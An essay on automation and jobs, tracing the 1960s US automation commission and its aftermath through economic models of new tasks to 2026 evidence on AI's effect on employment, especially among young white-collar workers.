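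The commission also recommended a floor under family income. Under the existing welfare rules, a family generally lost a dollar of benefits for every dollar it earned. The commission asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which a family would always gain from working. A family with no earnings might receive $2,000 a year and lose 50 cents of it for each dollar earned, so if it earned $1,000, it would have $2,500 in total. The commission also proposed 14 years of free public education, which would add two years after high school.

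Congress later adopted parts of this programme, often for reasons that had little to do with automation. In 1971 it began paying for public service jobs on a large scale. About 750,000 people held these jobs at the peak in 1978, but Congress ended the scheme in the early 1980s and never guaranteed a job to everyone who wanted one. President Richard Nixon's plan for a minimum family income passed the House in 1970 but not the Senate. Congress created a national minimum income for elderly, blind and disabled people in 1972, and in 1975 it added a tax credit for low-paid working parents, which works partly like a negative income tax. Two free years of college never became national policy, though some states later stopped charging tuition at community colleges.

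The commission agreed unanimously that adjusting to new technology depended most on having enough total income and employment, so Reuther and the other union leaders accepted Solow's side of the main argument. They disagreed with the business members mostly about what government should do next. The union leaders, with support from Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, regretted that the report lacked a "tone of urgency". The union leaders also wanted national economic planning, and Bell and Young supported them.

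Philip Sporn, an electric power executive, complained that the report gave too little credit to the benefits of technology, and Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments joined him. Both also opposed a proposal to put the state employment services under federal control. Sporn and the union leaders both opposed a plan to base regional development on Federal Reserve districts.

Johnson had also asked the commission to consider working hours. The members debated this at length but could not agree, and they decided not to publish their differences. The report therefore has no common position on Keynes's remedy of sharing out the remaining work.

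### Did the displaced workers recover?

In 2014, Conversable Economist concluded that the fear of chronically high unemployment had been "unfounded". That is right about total employment. Firms kept installing computers and output per hour kept rising, yet unemployment had fallen to 3.8% by the month the commission's report appeared. According to a 2015 essay in The New York Review of Books, the economy was already close to full employment by then and worry about machines had died down.

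The Vietnam War accounts for part of this success, because military spending and the draft both lowered unemployment, as they had in the Second World War. But the war can't explain the whole fall. In April 1965, before most of the military build-up, a Labor Department official put recent unemployment at 4.7% in hearings published as U.S. Congress' *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965).

The government also found it hard to keep demand at the right level. Leontief had warned that higher spending might raise wages and prices instead of creating jobs. Consumer prices rose by less than 2% in 1965 and by more than 5% in 1969.

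As in the 1930s, the totals don't show how displaced workers fared. An average of 3.9 million people were unemployed at any one time in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point in the year. The commission estimated that between a third and a half of those 14.1 million, or roughly 5 to 7 million people, had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely, for all kinds of reasons. Some soon found equally good work. Others may have taken jobs at much lower pay or stopped looking, and either way they no longer counted as unemployed.

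The commission acknowledged the worst cases. Coal mining employment fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, leaving much of Appalachia in poverty. The number of people working on farms fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Those who left for an education often did well, but too many, the commission wrote, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". Black workers were especially likely to suffer, because their schooling had often been poor and employers and unions discriminated against them. In 1964 the unemployment rate for nonwhite workers was 9.8%, about twice the rate for whites.

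Public concern depended more on the unemployment rate than on what was happening to these workers. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), automation began to seriously harm American industry only after the 1973–74 recession, and by then there was little public debate about it.

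## Could AI break the pattern, and has it begun to?

Machines displaced millions of Americans in the twentieth century, yet total employment kept growing. Many people conclude that AI will follow the same course. Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal takes this view in *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don't Bet on It Now* (2026). The argument from history has three premises:

1. Earlier machines displaced large numbers of workers.
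2. New tasks and rising demand for goods created enough work to make up for the lost jobs.
3. AI resembles those machines in whatever respect made this possible.

The first two premises are about the past, and the record since the 1930s supports them for the economy as a whole. History alone can't establish the third, which is about AI. To judge it, we need to know why the work came back.

### Why the work came back

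Daron Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. It also lowers costs, which creates some jobs in the way Compton described. But if nothing else happened, people would do a shrinking share of the work. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks have prevented this, because people could at first do them better than machines.

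Suppose a firm makes a product in ten equally costly tasks, all done by people. Machines take over three, which leaves people with 70% of the work. The firm then adds two tasks that only people can do, such as maintaining the machines and advising customers. People now do nine of the twelve tasks, or 75%. If machines take over three more and no new tasks appear, people's share falls to 50%.

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how automation and new tasks had affected the demand for labour in the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced demand by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by about 0.47%, so the two almost cancelled out. Between 1987 and 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Acemoglu and Restrepo could not observe the tasks directly, so they inferred them from the share of each industry's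 income that went to workers. Anything else that lowered this share, such as weaker unions, could therefore be mistaken for automation.

*Robots and Jobs* (2020), a study of industrial robots, is the strongest evidence that the pattern had weakened before generative AI. It compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. To avoid mistaking a local slump for an effect of robots, it predicted each area's use of robots from its earlier mix of industries and from how quickly European factories in the same industries had adopted them. It estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of Americans with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, and that robots eliminated roughly 400,000 jobs over the period.

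New work did not make up for this loss in the places where robots arrived, but the loss came to only about 0.3% of American employment. That national figure depends on assumptions about how much other areas gained from cheaper goods. In Germany, which used more robots per worker, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs offset the manufacturing jobs that robots eliminated, so robots did not reduce total employment there.

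### Are people like horses?

Leontief's fable of the horses describes what happens when no new tasks appear. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Tractors made farms more productive, but this didn't help the horses, because farmers had no new tasks for which they preferred horses to engines.

People have done better because they could learn other work. In 1982 Leontief warned that computers were starting to take over mental tasks, but American employment in management, professional, sales and office jobs has more than doubled since then. Computers then could do only what programmers could write down as explicit rules, so they took over the routine parts of office work and left the rest to people.

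Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, points out that new tasks protect workers from job loss only if machines can't do those tasks. If an AI system could learn a new task as soon as it appeared, and do it as well as a person for less money, the task would create no jobs for people.

Korinek and Donghyun Suh worked out under what conditions this would happen in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They ranked tasks by complexity and assumed that machines gradually master more complex ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can keep rising indefinitely. If people can only do tasks up to a certain complexity, and machines reach that level, wages collapse.

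Wages could collapse even if people could still find work. If an AI system can do an hour of an accountant's work for $3, nobody will pay an accountant more than that unless they prefer dealing with a person. While computer chips are scarce, companies may save them for more valuable work and leave accounting to people, which would keep accountants' pay higher. But if companies can build as many chips as they want, accountants lose that protection, and few would accept the very low wage on offer.

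Some developers want to build such a machine. In *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, published by In These Times, Martin Ford describes a start-up called Mechanize that aims for "a fully automated economy" and notes that American workers earn around $18 trillion a year. By contrast, the makers of telephone switches wanted to replace operators but had no plans to replace typists and waitresses.

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal brought together Korinek, David Autor and Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, for *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* (2026). Autor replied that technology automates but also "creates new expertise and new work". According to MIT News, he did not expect a world where "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value".

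Autor's reply is convincing as long as machines lack these abilities, and his research on new work since 1940 supports it. But Korinek's argument doesn't require judgment or know-how to become worthless. It only requires machines to supply them more cheaply, just as tractors took over pulling ploughs even though the work was still valuable. Empathy is a better example for Autor, because a patient may want it from another person, whatever a machine can do. We don't yet know how many jobs such preferences could support.

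Gimbel focuses more on the transition than on the final outcome. In April 2026 she said the pressing question about a technological shock was "how painful is it going to be?", as quoted in the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*. This usefully corrects Korinek's argument, because workers could suffer badly from AI long before it could do every task, or even if it never could.

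Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, published in November 2026, gives another reason to doubt a sudden collapse, which is that most jobs combine several tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. The United States now has more than 500 approved AI products for medical imaging, yet it is short of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists check them against patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and discuss the results with other people. An ageing population also needs more scans.

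Radiology shows that automating a task need not eliminate a job. But radiology is a licensed profession with growing demand and serious consequences for mistakes, so it was likely to be one of the harder jobs to automate. Also, having several tasks in a job protects the worker only while machines can't do the other tasks.

### What the job figures show

National figures show no sign of mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Employers had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, though they cut 6,000 in November.

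The fall in unemployment is less reassuring than it looks. About 900,000 fewer people were unemployed than a year earlier, but in the same survey about 120,000 fewer people had jobs. The labour force, which includes only people working or looking for work, had shrunk by a million. If the share of adults in the labour force had stayed at 62.5% instead of falling to 61.8%, and none of the extra people had found work, the unemployment rate would have been about 5.1%.

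AI isn't the obvious cause of the fall in participation, because retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force, and most of the fall had happened by January, when the Bureau usually updates its population estimates. Economists disagreed about what the November report meant. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, quoted Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong" because most people who wanted work already had it. But hourly pay had risen by 3% in a year while prices had risen by 3.7%, and employers competing for scarce workers usually raise pay faster than that.

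White-collar employment looks weaker than total employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that white-collar jobs had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million. The country had about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if they had kept growing at their 2005 to 2019 pace. The researchers warned that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree might explain part of the gap. The estimate also assumes that the earlier trend would have continued.

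The Economist was more optimistic in September, in *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*. It estimated that AI had created about a million American jobs, against roughly 200,000 layoffs that employers had attributed to AI since mid-2023. Many of the new jobs were in building data centres. Engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists had together gained about 730,000 jobs above trend since 2022. The Economist acknowledged that employment had fallen by about 10% among customer service workers and 15% among administrative assistants since January 2023.

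Comparing a million new jobs with 200,000 layoffs may make the balance look better than it is, because a company that stops hiring doesn't announce layoffs. The Economist thought the new jobs would also more than make up for weaker office hiring, but that is much harder to estimate. Construction jobs may also disappear once the data centres are finished.

### Are young workers losing out?

If companies respond to AI by hiring less, people looking for their first job should be affected before other workers. The best-known evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026, updated in August). They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could help with or do.

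Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is now 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the rest. That gap was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found no widespread job displacement across the economy. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly used AI to support their own work, which fits Rotman's view that how companies use AI matters.

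Critics have offered other explanations. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring by technology companies and to remote work. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and accounted for remote work and interest rates. The gap has also kept widening since interest rates peaked.

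The researchers acknowledge that some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. That caution seems right, because the combination of age, occupation and type of AI use makes AI a plausible cause but doesn't show how much of the 19% is due to AI.

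Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage in a different measure, unemployment. They used the official household survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with previous summers, because graduates always have more trouble finding work in summer. Unemployment had not jumped, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu included graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

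Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a restaurant widens the gap in exposed occupations, but isn't unemployed. Something similar happened to young women after telephone companies stopped hiring operators. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against mass joblessness among graduates, but little evidence of whether they found the jobs they had studied for.

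The same problem affects the findings of Peter McCrory, the head of economics at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. In July 2026 he reported that unemployment had not risen, relative to other workers, among those in jobs where people use Claude to automate many tasks. But official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. Someone who has never had a job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, even if programming is the only work they are looking for. McCrory's method is therefore better at detecting layoffs than jobs that young people never get.

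McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, treated McCrory's data as a rebuttal of this warning. The data count against the idea that AI was already replacing workers on a large scale, but the period Amodei's warning covers runs until 2030.

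Evidence from France also suggests that hiring changes first. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023. The largest effects were among low-paid service workers, whose wage growth had been unusually fast after the pandemic and might have slowed anyway. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, by contrast, found changes in employment but not in base pay. The disagreement is a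 reason not to put much weight on either estimate alone.

### A slow effect or a small one?

AI's abilities are growing much faster than any effect on jobs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks they can complete half the time, where length means how long a task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the limit was about an hour, mostly for software tasks. In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, using new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that the limit was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase each year.

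A model that can complete a 27-hour task half the time can't necessarily replace the person who does it. Somebody has to choose the task, check the result and deal with the failures. Much office work also has no answer that a program could check. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan emphasised this difference in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do.

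If they are right, we should expect low unemployment in 2026 whether or not AI eventually displaces a great many workers. Suppose that in one future AI eliminates a net 0.2% of jobs a year for five years and then stops. In another, it eliminates a net 0.1% in the first year, and the annual loss doubles every year after that. After three years, the losses are 0.6% in the first future and 0.7% in the second. Nobody could tell the two apart by the national unemployment rate, which often moves by a tenth of a point in a month for unrelated reasons. After eight years, the losses are 1% in the first and more than 25% in the second.

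Losses might not double every year, and companies might adjust fast enough to create more new work. But the example shows why three or four calm years are weak evidence about the next ten. The useful evidence may cover an even shorter period. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs that companies were cutting. If he is right, the payroll data up to June 2026 cover only about six months in which AI could do those jobs.

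Spending on AI makes the employment figures harder to interpret. Data centres create work for electricians and builders now, but the AI systems they run may displace office workers later. As in the 1960s, strong demand can keep total employment high while particular workers lose out. A fall in investment could also raise unemployment even if AI had displaced nobody.

Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* describes a Wall Street Journal panel of 16 economists who all expected AI to raise productivity. Eight predicted no change in the number of jobs, five a net loss and two a net gain. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Chandar were among the five who predicted a loss, though Chandar did not expect a "jobs bloodbath".

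The gap among young workers may be the best early test. If it spreads to people in their thirties and forties, or if displaced customer service workers stop finding other jobs, a large but slow effect on jobs becomes more likely. If it closes while companies use more AI, the effect is probably small, or new work is arriving fast enough to offset it.
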